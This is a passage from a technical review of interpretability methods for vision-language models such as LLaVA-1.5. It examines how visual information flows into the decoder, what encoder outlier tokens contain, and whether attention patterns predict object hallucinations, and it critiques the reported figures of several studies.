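It is less obvious that the lens should work at image positions, because LLaVA was never trained to predict words there. Neo and colleagues still found fitting words in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5, such as "diam" and "cross" on a sweater with a diamond pattern. They tested 170 photos with large objects and found that, in the best layer for each photo, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches gave the correct name. That layer was usually around the 26th. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%.

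By that depth, many decoder layers have processed the vector, so the logit lens can't show whether a word like "sweater" was already readable in the encoder's output or became readable only after the decoder processed it.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* introduced EmbedLens, which compares a vector with the decoder's input word embeddings and lists the words with the highest cosine similarity.

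The logit lens shows which word a vector would produce if the decoder stopped at that point, while EmbedLens shows which input word the vector resembles. Researchers can apply EmbedLens before the decoder's first layer, where any meaning it reveals must come from the encoder and projector. In deeper layers, EmbedLens can't separate what the encoder and projector contributed from what the decoder added.

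In the early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, EmbedLens recovered object names more often than the logit lens did. It also recovered some at the input, which qualifies Neo and colleagues' view that the projected vectors have no readable meaning. But the test was lenient, because it counted an object as found if its name was among the five words closest to any image token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so each name had up to 2,880 chances to match. A few readable tokens per object could produce a high score even if most of the object's patches resembled no relevant word.

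Both lenses always return a word or fragment, even if the vector has no verbal meaning. For the encoder's outliers, they return only fragments such as "igh". Even a readable word may not affect the answer. In a photo of apples, Neo and colleagues decoded numbers from background patches that seemed to refer to the number of apples. Replacing those tokens didn't change the description, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions. They therefore probably came from the decoder's processing of other tokens, and the model didn't need them at those positions.

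### Following relevance back through the layers

Relevance propagation estimates how much each input token contributes to an answer, both directly and through other tokens, without blocking anything. The simplest form, attention rollout, multiplies the attention maps of successive layers. In the earlier example, it would count both patch 300's direct 5% and what the patch supplied through "clock".

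Rollout still treats every attention weight as useful, so a sink can get a lot of undeserved credit. Later methods also multiply each attention weight by its gradient, here for the answer's score *y*. One common rule is

$$C^{(\ell)}=C^{(\ell-1)}+\bar{A}^{(\ell)}C^{(\ell-1)},\qquad \bar{A}^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_h^{(\ell)}}\odot A_h^{(\ell)}\right)^{+}$$

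$A_h^{(\ell)}$ is the attention map of head *h* in layer $\ell$, *H* is the number of heads, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. *C* starts as a table in which every token is relevant only to itself. Each layer then adds the relevance a token gains by attending to others. After the last layer, the row for the last position gives the relevance of every input token to the answer.

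*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) notes that maps of this type agree better with human explanations than raw attention does. However, a map that looks sensible to people may not show how the model reached its answer. This rule also leaves out the MLPs and any evidence against the answer.

Gradients can also understate the importance of duplicate evidence. If two patches each clearly show a clock, a small change to either one hardly affects the answer, so both can appear unimportant. Huang and colleagues used gradient-weighted attention to find a high overlap between encoder outliers and the decoder's top tokens, so their result has the same weakness.

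Neo and colleagues provide a useful check on gradient methods in general. They used integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of steps from a neutral input to the real one, to find the image tokens that mattered most for recognizing an object. When they replaced the top 40 with an average image token, LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 49% of its descriptions, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. Replacing the tokens on and directly around the object, about 33 on average, had this effect in 72%. Selecting tokens by integrated gradients therefore worked far better than selecting them at random, but less well than selecting them by the object's location.

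### Splitting information into visual and linguistic parts

Wu and colleagues measured how much the image tokens and the question's tokens reveal about the correct answer at each layer. They used partial information decomposition, which splits the total into four parts:

$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

$X_V$ and $X_L$ summarize the vectors at the image positions and the question positions, and *Y* is the answer. The left side is the mutual information between the two summaries together and the answer, or how much knowing both reduces uncertainty about the answer. *R* is the information about the answer that both summaries contain, $U_V$ is found only at the image positions, $U_L$ only at the question positions, and *S* is available only by combining the two. For example, if a car is equally likely to be red or blue, and the question is chosen at random from "Is the car red?" and "Is the car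 blue?", neither the picture nor the question alone predicts the answer, but together they determine it, so all of the information is in *S*.

A decoder's vectors are too large for a direct calculation, so Wu and colleagues averaged all image vectors into one and all question vectors into another. They then compressed both, transformed them to follow a normal distribution, and applied a formula for normally distributed data. They did this for LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on the six question types that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues had used.

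Information found only at the image positions peaked in the first two layers and then declined. Information found only at the question positions rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total in the last layer, compared with 6% for the image positions. Wu and colleagues interpret this as visual evidence turning into language. This interpretation is consistent with the route found by knockout.

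$U_L$ refers to where the information is, so it includes any image information that has moved to the positions of the question's words. The 82% therefore does not mean that the model answers mostly from the wording. Averaging also weakens local details on the image side. An object that covers 12 of 576 patches contributes only about 2% of the average image vector, so the image positions may seem to hold less information than they do.

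The figures have more serious problems. Wu and colleagues say that joint information is below 2% at the end, but in their own results for LLaVA-1.5 it ranges from 2.5% to 11%, depending on the question type. They also report a total of 13.6 bits for a type of yes-or-no question, although the answer can contain at most one bit. The numbers therefore can't be literal amounts of information about the answer and are better read as a rough index.

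The method may also miss much of the joint information. Its formula, designed for bell-curve data, captures only linear relationships, and the matching in the car example isn't linear. Joint information stayed below 15% at every layer, although for yes-or-no questions about a picture we would expect it to be high in the first layers, where the question has barely drawn on the image.

Wu and colleagues checked their interpretation by blocking the question's attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that more information would remain only at the image positions, and that joint information and total information would both increase. All three happened for two of the six question types. For two others, the total fell slightly. For questions such as "Where is the dog?", the total grew by 10%, but the image positions still had no information of their own.

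For those questions, the information found only at the question positions rose by 9.5% when the question's words were blocked from attending to the image. If that information had been mostly visual evidence from the image, it should have fallen sharply. Some other token between the image and the question might have passed the evidence on, but more likely the index partly measures something else. The knockout results of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues are stronger evidence for the route than this analysis.

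### Unnatural inputs and spare routes

Knockout can also mislead, because a blocked model may enter a state that never occurred in training. InternVL2's apologies are probably an example. When the prompt's words receive nothing from the image, their vectors resemble those of a prompt without an image, and one of the apologies included a statement that the model had no access to images. The score of zero therefore doesn't prove that no visual information reached the reply, because the model may have had some and still produced a refusal instead of a description.

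Random blocking, as in Kim and colleagues' test, is a partial control, but it also cuts useful routes, so it can't isolate the harm caused by the unnatural state itself. To limit this harm, Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens they removed with the average of the image tokens from 50,000 photos, rather than with zeros. This keeps the input closer to normal, although an average of many different vectors is usually shorter than any of them and matches no real patch.

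The effects of blocking a sink are especially hard to interpret. Blocking it removes its information but also shifts the attention it would have received to other tokens, which may then contribute more than usual. A worse answer could come from either change. If the answer stays the same, another token may have taken over the sink's role.

Spare routes cause the opposite error by making a route that normally carries information look unimportant. If the prompt's words and direct attention both supply "pigeon", blocking only one leaves the word in the description. For example, Neo and colleagues found that blocking the object's tokens in any one group of layers left performance at 0.82 or higher, but blocking them in all layers lowered it to 0.67. Researchers can detect spare routes by blocking several routes at once, but this puts the model in an even less natural state.

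### Tracing from the encoder onward

Most of this work starts with the projected image tokens at the decoder's input. This includes the knockout experiments, the logit-lens readings and Wu and colleagues' analysis. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues analyze only the decoder because that is where the model combines image and text. These methods can show that the token at patch 300 matters, but not whether its information came from that patch or from elsewhere in the image through the encoder's attention.

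Unlike the other studies in this section, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* follows individual tokens from the encoder into the decoder. It marks high-norm tokens in CLIP, finds the word they most resemble after the projector, and uses that word as a label to track them through the decoder. This method does not show which parts of the picture supplied the tokens' content. Jiang and colleagues also connect the encoder to the decoder in their register experiment, where they change the encoder and observe the decoder's attention.

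Neo and colleagues' data give indirect evidence about what the encoder moves between image tokens. They used only photos in which LLaVA-1.5 recognized an object but no longer did once they covered it with noise. They then left the photo intact and replaced the object's tokens at the decoder's input. Even when they also replaced all tokens up to two positions away, the model named the object in 23% of the descriptions that had originally mentioned it.

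Covering the object's pixels had prevented the model from recognizing it, so in these cases some information about the object had probably spread to more distant image tokens inside the encoder. A knockout that starts at the decoder's input would attribute this information to whichever patches ended up holding it. The 23% is a rough figure because the noise may also have disturbed how the model processed the rest of the scene.

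## What the encoder's outlier tokens tell the decoder

Information about an object can spread to distant image tokens inside the encoder, and the encoder's outlier tokens are an obvious place to look for it. Luo and colleagues believe the outliers carry a coarse summary of the scene, which helps the decoder answer questions about the picture as a whole. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* argues instead that the outliers are nearly the same in every picture and contain nothing specific to any one. Both studies rely heavily on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a difference between models probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

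### Evidence for a summary of the scene

Luo and colleagues mapped which patches attend to a given token in CLIP's next-to-last layer. In their three example pictures, an ordinary token received attention mostly from its neighbors, while an outlier received attention from patches all over the foreground or all over the background, depending on the attention head. They conclude that outliers capture high-level context. But the maps are weak evidence about an outlier's content, because they show which tokens attend to it, not what information it has taken from them.

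They also turned image tokens into words. They passed the tokens through all the layers of LLaVA's decoder and blocked attention to the image tokens, so that none could pick up information from another. They then converted each final vector into a word, as the logit lens does. For 300 photos of cats and 300 of people, the outliers' words were strongly associated with the main object, while far fewer of the ordinary tokens' words fit. This comparison favors the outliers somewhat, because many ordinary tokens show a wall or a lawn, where "cat" would be wrong. Comparing the outliers with ordinary tokens from the cat itself would be more informative.

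Luo and colleagues got clearer numbers from linear probes, which they trained on 4,000 COCO examples and tested on 1,000 for each task. They compared the average of an image's outlier tokens with the average of five random ordinary tokens, both taken from the encoder.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | CLIP, ordinary / outliers | SigLIP, ordinary / outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object, out of 10 kinds | 10% | 51.2% / 86.5% | 64.7% / 85.0% |
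| Brightness, out of 4 levels | 25% | 36.1% / 65.3% | 51.5% / 72.2% |
| Quarter of the picture the object is in | 25% | 29.5% / 31.0% | 28.0% / 34.5% |
| Number of objects, from 1 to 4 | 25% | 44.7% / 55.5% | 49.5% / 59.9% |

The outliers carry a lot of information about the main object and the lighting but very little about where the object is. They must also differ from picture to picture, because if their vectors were always the same, a probe's accuracy at identifying the object would be at chance, 10%, instead of 86.5%.

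*YARD* (2026), a method for reducing hallucinations, similarly uses register tokens as a deliberately degraded version of the image that keeps its coarse meaning but lacks fine local detail.

### Evidence for interchangeable placeholders

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* grouped LLaVA-1.5's projected image tokens from 10,000 COCO photos by similarity and classed them as sink, dead or alive. Sink tokens, which include both the encoder's outliers and the decoder's own sinks, are nearly identical across pictures. Dead tokens are too, and they make up about 30% of the total but receive less than 8% of the attention from text to the image. The remaining 60% or so are alive tokens, whose vectors are closer to those of words and depend on what the picture shows.

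Dead tokens emerge around layer 21 of CLIP's 24, long after the outliers, so they are a separate phenomenon. EmbedLens still returns only punctuation and word fragments for both.

A single alive token can hold several facts. The researchers shrank objects until each fitted into one patch, then asked LLaVA-1.5 about them. The model recognized six of the objects, and for five of those it also got the color and number right. But few alive tokens can be read as the object they show. EmbedLens found the correct name for only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's box at the decoder's input, and for about 10% after the seventh layer.

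The paper gives two reasons to doubt that the outliers are useful to the decoder. The average outliers of different photos have a similarity of more than 0.99, and LLaVA-1.5 does just as well without them. Removing them before they reach the decoder changed the average score from 52.7 to 52.8. No score on the twelve benchmarks moved by more than 0.6 points, and the POPE score stayed at 85.9.

Removing the dead tokens raised the average to 53.7, mostly because the model got better at locating objects. When the researchers instead removed the same number of other tokens at random, the average fell to 50.1.

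Removing some 170 mostly informative tokens lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, so removing a handful of any kind would probably leave it almost unchanged. The outlier-removal test therefore shows that outliers are not crucial on these benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether they contain information. The benchmarks also omitted the math and logic problems on which Luo and colleagues report some of their clearest gains.

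The division into three types may not apply to newer models. LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same repetitive clusters as the 7B version, but the researchers found none in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, which use different encoders.

### Answering from a few tokens

Gong and colleagues tested what a few image tokens can supply on their own by passing LLaVA-1.5's decoder only the tokens that received the most [CLS] attention. They used POPE, detailed captions and four parts of MME, which asks two questions about each picture, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. The score for each part of MME is the percentage of correct answers plus the percentage of pictures with both answers correct, for a maximum of 200. Random guessing scores about 75 per part, and always giving the same answer scores 50.

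| Image tokens kept | POPE accuracy | MME, out of 800 | Objects present that the caption names | Named objects that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 472 | 61.4% | 18.4% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 505 | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 80.1% | 500 | 67.0% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 80.2% | 473 | 60.5% | 14.4% |
| 100 | 81.7% | 462 | 67.0% | 15.1% |
| All 576 | 83.8% | 536 | 68.1% | 16.8% |

With one token, LLaVA-1.5 came within about two points of its normal POPE accuracy. Chance is 50%, but a model could beat that without seeing the picture. Gong and colleagues used only the version of POPE that picks absent objects at random, and the objects that are present tend to be common, so a model could do fairly well by answering yes for common objects and no for rare ones. Knowing roughly what the scene is would help further, since a kitchen makes an oven likely and a giraffe unlikely. POPE's adversarial version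 would be a harder test of what the token contains.

The captions are hard to explain as guesswork. With one token, the model named 61.4% of the objects present, and only 18.4% of the objects it named weren't there. A model that listed common objects regardless of the picture would make many more mistakes. In one example, the model used a single token to describe a woman in a green shirt holding a red umbrella in the rain.

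However, the caption results for 5 and 100 tokens are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The other scores don't rise steadily with the number of tokens, and the MME score is lower with 100 tokens than with one.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show that outliers are better than other tokens. An ordinary token might do quite well too, since Darcet and colleagues' probe classified 65.8% of ImageNet photos correctly from one ordinary patch. Gong and colleagues chose tokens by [CLS] attention instead of norm, so only the first few are likely to be large-norm outliers.

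Luo and colleagues selected tokens by norm and compared keeping only the outliers with keeping only the other tokens. They took 600 image-question pairs from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate how complex each picture was and how much each question depended on the whole picture. Keeping only the outliers worked well on what they call global tasks, which had simple pictures. Removing the outliers helped on local tasks, which had complex pictures and questions about details.

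The pattern is less clear in their scores on individual benchmarks. They retrained LLaVA-7B with separate projectors for the two kinds of token and then tested it with both kinds, with outliers only and with ordinary tokens only:

| Test | Both | Outliers only | Ordinary tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions (MME) | 136.7 | 63.3 | 141.7 |
| Code reasoning (MME) | 55.0 | 72.5 | 57.5 |
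| Geometry (MathVista) | 23.4% | 28.9% | 21.8% |
| Logic (MathVista) | 13.5% | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 69.6% | 65.3% | 68.9% |

The outlier tokens do best on code, geometry and logic, which is strange if they hold a rough summary of the image without much layout, since a geometry problem depends on where each angle is. However, the highest code score, 72.5, is slightly below what random guessing would give. The logic scores are consistent with a set of 37 questions, so the gain there is three more correct answers. The model may have answered from the wording of the question and done better with less of the image to interfere. Testing it without an image would show whether this is true.

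The position scores are easier to interpret. When Luo and colleagues gave an ordinary LLaVA-7B only the outlier tokens, its score fell from 133 to 55 on positions and from 160 to 60 on counting. Both are close to the 50 it would get by always giving the same answer. This fits the probes' poor position results but not the results of Gong and colleagues, whose model scored 98 on positions and 82 on counting with a single token. Differences in the two groups' selection rules and training may explain the discrepancy.

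### Replacing tokens on and off the object

Neo and colleagues also compared outlier tokens with the tokens on an object by replacing each kind with the average image token. The table shows how often the model then stopped identifying the object when describing the image, answering a yes-or-no question about the object, or answering an open question.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | LLaVA-1.5, description / yes-no / open | LLaVA-Phi, description / yes-no / open |
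|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% / 15% / 33% | 47% / 28% / 42% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% / 51% / 87% | 83% / 86% / 96% |
| Register-like | 3.1 | 5% / 0% / 3% | 8% / 0% / 2% |
| Random | 5 | 0% / 0% / 1% | 4% / 0% / 0% |

Removing the register-like tokens did little harm, although the object's own tokens had an advantage in numbers in this experiment. Removing five random tokens had a similarly small effect. The paper describes a set of 4,318 images, but LLaVA-1.5's percentages in the first two tests all fit fractions of 39 or 41, so they seem to come from about 40 images. The 5% for register-like tokens would then be only two images. LLaVA-Phi's results are more finely graded, so they probably come from more images. When LLaVA-Phi described a picture, removing the register-like tokens mattered slightly more than removing random ones.

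Neo and colleagues conclude that information about an object is mostly where the object is. This is well supported, but their choice of pictures makes the experiment a poor test for a scene summary. The objects covered only about 2% to 4% of the image, so a coarse summary would probably omit them. The researchers also kept only pictures in which the model missed the object once noise covered it. This excluded cases where the model could infer the object from the rest of the scene, which are the cases where a summary would help most.

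The register-like tokens of Neo and colleagues may not be quite the same as the encoder outliers of Luo and colleagues. Neo and colleagues chose tokens whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average. They apparently measured the norms after the projector, where norms can differ from those in the encoder.

### Moving the outliers and giving them their own projector

If outliers summarize the scene, moving them to the front of the image sequence should help, because the other image tokens can then attend to them. Luo and colleagues report the following gains from this change on the LLaVA evaluation average, which covers four benchmarks:

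| Model | Average before / after | Reported gain | MathVista before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 70.99 / 71.01 | 0.02 | 62.9 / 63.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 61.68 / 61.74 | 0.06 | 49.4 / 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 61.35 / 61.56 | 0.21 | 37.2 / 37.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.29 / 65.71 | 0.42 | 43.1 / 43.5 |

The largest reported gain, for Phi-3.5-Vision, looks like an arithmetic error. The model's four scores before the move average 65.79, not the reported 65.29, so its average fell by 0.08 points. Scores for reading text in photos fell in three of the four models.

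The gains on MathVista, a test of math problems with pictures, are more consistent but still small, between 4 and 18 more correct answers out of 1,000. Luo and colleagues also moved the outliers to the end in two models, and both did worse on MathVista than with the outliers in front. They did not test moving an equal number of ordinary tokens to the front, so the gains may have little to do with what the outliers contain.

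They also suspected that a single projector can't translate both kinds of token well, because their vectors are so different. Their system, DIYSink, has one projector for the outliers and another for the rest. Each projector first trains separately on its own kind of token. Then both train together with the decoder, which receives the outliers before the other tokens. Another component selects which kind of token to use for each question, or how much weight to give each kind.

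Models with separate projectors scored higher even without that component. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ScienceQA rose from 57.8% to 60.6%, and the total MME score rose from 1,381 to 1,439. In a 3-billion-parameter model, ScienceQA accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.8%, and the total MME score rose from 1,455 to 1,679.

But the larger model's improvement depended on the order of the tokens. With separate projectors and the outlier tokens placed last, its MME score was 1,318, lower than with a single projector. Its baseline also seems unusually weak, scoring 51.1% on GQA against 58.0% for the much smaller model. In LLaVA-7B, the full system raised the average score on the four general benchmarks by only 0.04 to 0.21 points.

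These experiments suggest that the usual design may not make the best use of outlier tokens. They are poor evidence about what those tokens contain, because changing the order or the projector can affect training and attention in many other ways.

### How both findings could be true

Even a very high similarity score leaves some room for a part of each outlier that depends on the image. Suppose the average outlier of image A is $c+d_A$ and that of image B is $c+d_B$. The part $c$ is common to all images, and the parts $d_A$ and $d_B$ are specific to each. If the specific parts have the same length $\lVert d\rVert$ and are at right angles to $c$ and to each other, the cosine similarity of the two outliers is

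$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

For a similarity of 0.99, $d$ would be about 10% as long as $c$. Luo and colleagues give an example of an outlier with a norm of 177.7. Its specific part, $d$, could have a length of about 18, more than a third of the length of their example of an ordinary token. A similarity above 0.99 would make $d$ shorter, but possibly still long enough for the probes.

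This would also explain why the two attempts to read outliers as words gave such different results. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* averaged a cluster of outliers before the decoder's first layer and got the fragment "igh". Averaging over many images keeps what the tokens share and cancels most of the rest. Luo and colleagues read individual tokens after the last layer, and by then the decoder could have amplified the part specific to the image.

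Redundancy could explain the rest. Keeping only a few tokens tests what information they can supply, while removing them tests whether the decoder can get that information elsewhere. If an outlier and dozens of ordinary tokens all indicate a kitchen, the decoder can identify the kitchen from the outlier alone but can also do so without it. The register experiment by Jiang and colleagues fits this explanation, since their model's average score did not change when the decoder received neither the outliers nor the register that replaced them.

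The outliers in CLIP-based models carry some information about the image, mainly its general content, but the decoder rarely needs it. Both explanations are therefore partly right but overstated. This is an inference from separate experiments with different models and selection rules, and none of the studies tested the two explanations together.

A direct test would replace each image's outliers with an average outlier computed from thousands of other images, which would remove the information specific to that image and keep what outliers have in common. Researchers would run the test with the outliers as the decoder's only image tokens, then again with all the ordinary tokens present, and compare both with a condition that has no image. If outliers are only placeholders, the replacement should make no difference in either case. If they carry a summary that the decoder can use, accuracy with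 outliers alone should fall to the no-image level. With the ordinary tokens present, a drop would mean that the decoder depends on that summary, and no drop would mean that it gets the same information elsewhere.

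## Whether shared attention patterns go with false descriptions

Gong and colleagues claim that encoder outliers cause hallucinations by misleading the decoder. They base this on the premises that the outliers hold coarse and partly wrong information about the picture, and that LLaVA-1.5's decoder attends to the outliers more when it names an object that isn't there than when it names a real one.

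Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an object that isn't in the picture has no patches of its own. When the model mentions a plant that is there, the plant's patches draw attention away from the rest of the picture. If the model mentions a clock and there is none, that attention has to go elsewhere, and some of it will probably land on the outliers. Their share would then rise as a result of a mistake that had some other cause.

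### What LLaVA-1.5 gets wrong with only the outliers

Gong and colleagues base the premise about content on their experiment with only a few image tokens. They describe the error rate as "quite high" and say that the model tended to add objects that usually appear together. False objects were slightly more common in captions written from one token than in those written from the full image. But with the top ten tokens, which they treat as outliers in LLaVA-1.5, 14.4% of the named objects were false, compared with 16.8% for the full image.

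The POPE results support this. With only ten outlier tokens instead of all 576, LLaVA-1.5's precision rose from 92.3% to 94.8% and its recall fell from 73.7% to 63.9%. These figures imply that the model wrongly said yes to about 3.5% of the absent objects with ten tokens and 6.1% with the full image. Most of its errors with the outlier tokens alone were therefore missed objects rather than invented ones.

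A single token did worse, with wrong "yes" answers for about 7.9% of the absent objects, so the premise may hold for the strongest outlier. The test also used only POPE's easiest version. The outliers could still do harm in combination with the other tokens, which this experiment can't rule out.

### A gap of half a percentage point

Gong and colleagues compared true and false descriptions on *F*, the share of the decoder's image attention that lands on the encoder's top three tokens. They used CHAIR to identify described objects that were not in the image.

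| Unit of comparison | *F* when false | *F* when true | Difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that name objects | 6.05% | 5.51% | 0.54 points | 10% |
| Whole captions | 5.54% | 5.39% | 0.15 points | 3% |

Their plots also show a higher overlap between the two attention maps when the model hallucinates, particularly for the most attended tokens.

The paper gives no standard deviation, confidence interval or significance test for these values, and it doesn't report how many false words were used to calculate them. A thousand captions contain thousands of object words, so a 10% gap might well be more than noise. The 3% gap is harder to trust without a measure of spread.

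*F* is also a ratio, so it can rise without any extra attention to the outliers. If attention to the three outliers stayed the same while total attention to the image fell by 9%, *F* would rise from 5.51% to 6.05%, which would account for the whole difference between true and false objects. A decline of that size is plausible, since *IKOD* found that average attention to the image was lower at false objects in all eight models it examined, by 0.1% to 9.7%.

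### Later words, weaker attention

*IKOD* (2025), a paper on a decoding method, offers one reason for this decline. In captions for 500 COCO images, false objects appeared later than true ones, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of the caption's length. Attention to the image also tends to fall as a caption grows, because the model has more text to attend to. Any measure that changes with position will therefore differ between true and false objects, even if it is unrelated to hallucination.

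An object's position in the caption can even reverse a comparison between true and false objects. Suppose true objects receive 20% of the attention early in a caption and 10% late in it, while false objects receive 22% and 12%. False objects get more attention at both positions. But if 80% of true objects come early and 80% of false ones come late, the overall averages are 18% for true objects and 14% for false ones. *HaloProbe* (2026) found this kind of reversal, called Simpson's paradox, when it compared the image attention of true and false objects at the same position. It found a similar problem with repetition, because captions repeat true and false objects at different rates.

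*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that position works as a shortcut because models tend to mention small, inconspicuous objects late, and these are also the hardest to recognize. It tested SVAR, a detector that flags an object as false when the model attends little to the image while naming it. When the order of the objects varied, SVAR and a similar detector, PAS, fell behind methods based on the content of the model's internal vectors.

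Gong and colleagues don't report a comparison of words at the same position, so position could explain some or all of their gap, or could be masking a larger one. How common an object is may also matter. A model probably needs less visual evidence to write "chair" than "giraffe", and if it hallucinates common objects more often, the false group will contain more such words. A fairer comparison would match each false object with a true one of the same category at a similar point in a caption.

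### Equal attention to different content

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that models hallucinate because they attend too little to the image. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO images and recorded how the model divided its attention between image and text at each word. At words that name objects, attention to the image was high in the first one or two layers, low until layer 19, dominant in layers 20 to 27 and lower again at the end. At other words, attention to the image was low after the first layers.

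In layers 20 to 27, they found no systematic difference in total image attention between true and false objects. The supplement to *Same Attention, Different Truths* also reports no statistically significant difference in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B or Qwen2-VL-7B, each measured over its own range of layers. A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal, and this comparison also doesn't hold position fixed. Still, much lower image attention at false objects should have shown up in at least one of the four models.

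The content of the patches that received the most attention did differ between correct and false descriptions. Wang and colleagues read these patches with the logit lens. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the patches produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named a cell phone that wasn't there, its attention was on a blurry patch of ground, which did not produce "cell phone" or anything similar.

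A detector based on this difference checks whether any of an object's three most attended patches yields a matching word. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for SVAR on the same captions. The content of the attended patches therefore separates true from false objects better than the amount of attention does, at least in LLaVA-1.5. The detector's F1 was only 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, where the logit lens returns meaningful words only in the last one or two layers.

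### Attention before and after the softmax

Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*. They took about 3,000 object words from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, sorted them by attention to the image and divided them into nine equal groups. About 28% of the objects were false in the group with the least attention, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention.

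However, their measure is not the attention weight. For each layer $l$, they average the raw scores that go into the softmax:

$$h_l=\frac{1}{HN}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{q_m\cdot k_{m,j}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *H* is the number of heads, *N* the number of image tokens, $q_m$ the word's query in head *m*, and $k_{m,j}$ the key of image token *j*. Every image token counts equally in this average, including hundreds that receive almost no weight after the softmax.

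The two measures can therefore rank the same words in opposite orders. Suppose that all 576 image tokens score 0 for one word, and that for another word, ten score 8 and 566 score −1. The second word has the lower average, −0.84. But if the exponentiated text scores sum to, say, 1,000 for each word, the image receives 37% of the first word's attention and 97% of the second's. Adding the same number to all of a word's scores, for both text and image, would also change $h_l$ without changing any attention weights.

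| Source of the result | What it measures | Decoder layers | Result for false objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Share of image attention on three encoder outliers | Not specified | Slightly higher share |
| Wang and colleagues | Total attention weight on the image | 20–27 | No clear difference |
| SVAR, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Total attention weight on the image | 5–18 | Low weight detects them with an F1 of 0.68 |
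| Jana and colleagues | Average score of the image tokens before the softmax | Not specified | More common among the lowest scores |

SVAR also covers earlier layers than those where Wang and colleagues found no difference. As defined in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), it adds up the attention weight on the image from layer 5 to layer 18. The amount of attention could differ between true and false objects in these layers and be similar in later ones.

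Jana and colleagues' result is also consistent with similar averages for true and false objects. If the eight groups with more attention had an average hallucination rate of 10.5%, the lowest group would contain about a quarter of all false objects and 9% of the true ones. The other three quarters would be spread over the remaining groups much as the true objects are. A low score would then help flag some hallucinations but be little help with most of them. Position may explain part of the pattern here too, since the comparison doesn't control for it.

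The two papers don't contradict each other, and neither tests Gong and colleagues' claim. Total attention to the image could be the same for true and false objects even if the outliers' share differed. The average score before the softmax is even less informative about outliers. If the scores of four outliers each rose by 5, their weights could increase many times over, but the average over 576 tokens would rise by only 0.03.

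### Removing the patches behind a false word

Removing an image patch can show whether it caused a false word, which attention maps can't show. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first looked for the decoder layers in which attention shows where an object is. In LLaVA-1.5, words for real objects put more than 55% of their image attention inside the object's box from layer 10 to layer 25, peaking in layer 15. *EAZY* then took the five image tokens that received the most attention from a false word in layer 15, replaced them with zeros at the decoder's input and generated the description again.

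The test used 200 COCO images chosen because LLaVA-1.5 reliably hallucinates on them. The model's descriptions included 284 false objects, and 74% of these disappeared. In one picture of a fruit stand, the model had reported apples and oranges that weren't there. Removing three tokens from a papaya eliminated both from the description, and the new description mentioned kiwis, which were in the picture. The logit lens decoded those three tokens as "apple" and "orange".

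When Che and colleagues removed the eight most attended tokens for each object, about 80% of false objects disappeared but only about 10% of real ones did, perhaps partly because a real object often covers many more than eight patches, so evidence for it remains. The real objects that did disappear tended to be small or at the edge of the picture.

It is less clear that the false objects depended on something misleading in the five tokens. Replacing each token with a neighboring one still removed 61% of the false objects, and replacing it with a random token from the same image removed 63%. A neighboring token often shows the same surface, so we might expect it to preserve a misleading resemblance. Some false objects may disappear after almost any change to the input. Che and colleagues don't report how many disappear when they zero five tokens elsewhere in the picture, which would show how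 common this is.

In a similar experiment on the image itself, Wang and colleagues covered the patches that received the most attention from a false word in layers 20 to 27, then generated the description again. They classified the error as visual uncertainty if the false object disappeared, and as a contextual prior if it stayed, meaning that the model named something because it usually belongs in such a scene. The ratio in LLaVA-1.5-7B was about two to one. They report no comparison with covering other patches of the same size, so the visual share may be inflated by false objects that would have disappeared whichever patches were covered.

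Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, include that control. They used POPE's adversarial questions, where LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly said yes to 453 of the 1,500 about absent objects. Before masking anything, they identified the object in each question's picture that stood out most, relative to its size, in the decoder's middle layers. They then covered either that object or an equally large area without any labeled object.

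They also matched each wrong answer with a correct "no" about the same kind of absent object, in a picture with a similar number of object types and a candidate object of similar size. This left 136 pairs. Covering the candidate object corrected 32 of the 136 wrong answers (23.5%), while covering the control area corrected three (2.2%). Compared with covering the control area, covering the object roughly halved the odds of "yes" against "no" for the wrong answers and had almost no effect for the correct ones.

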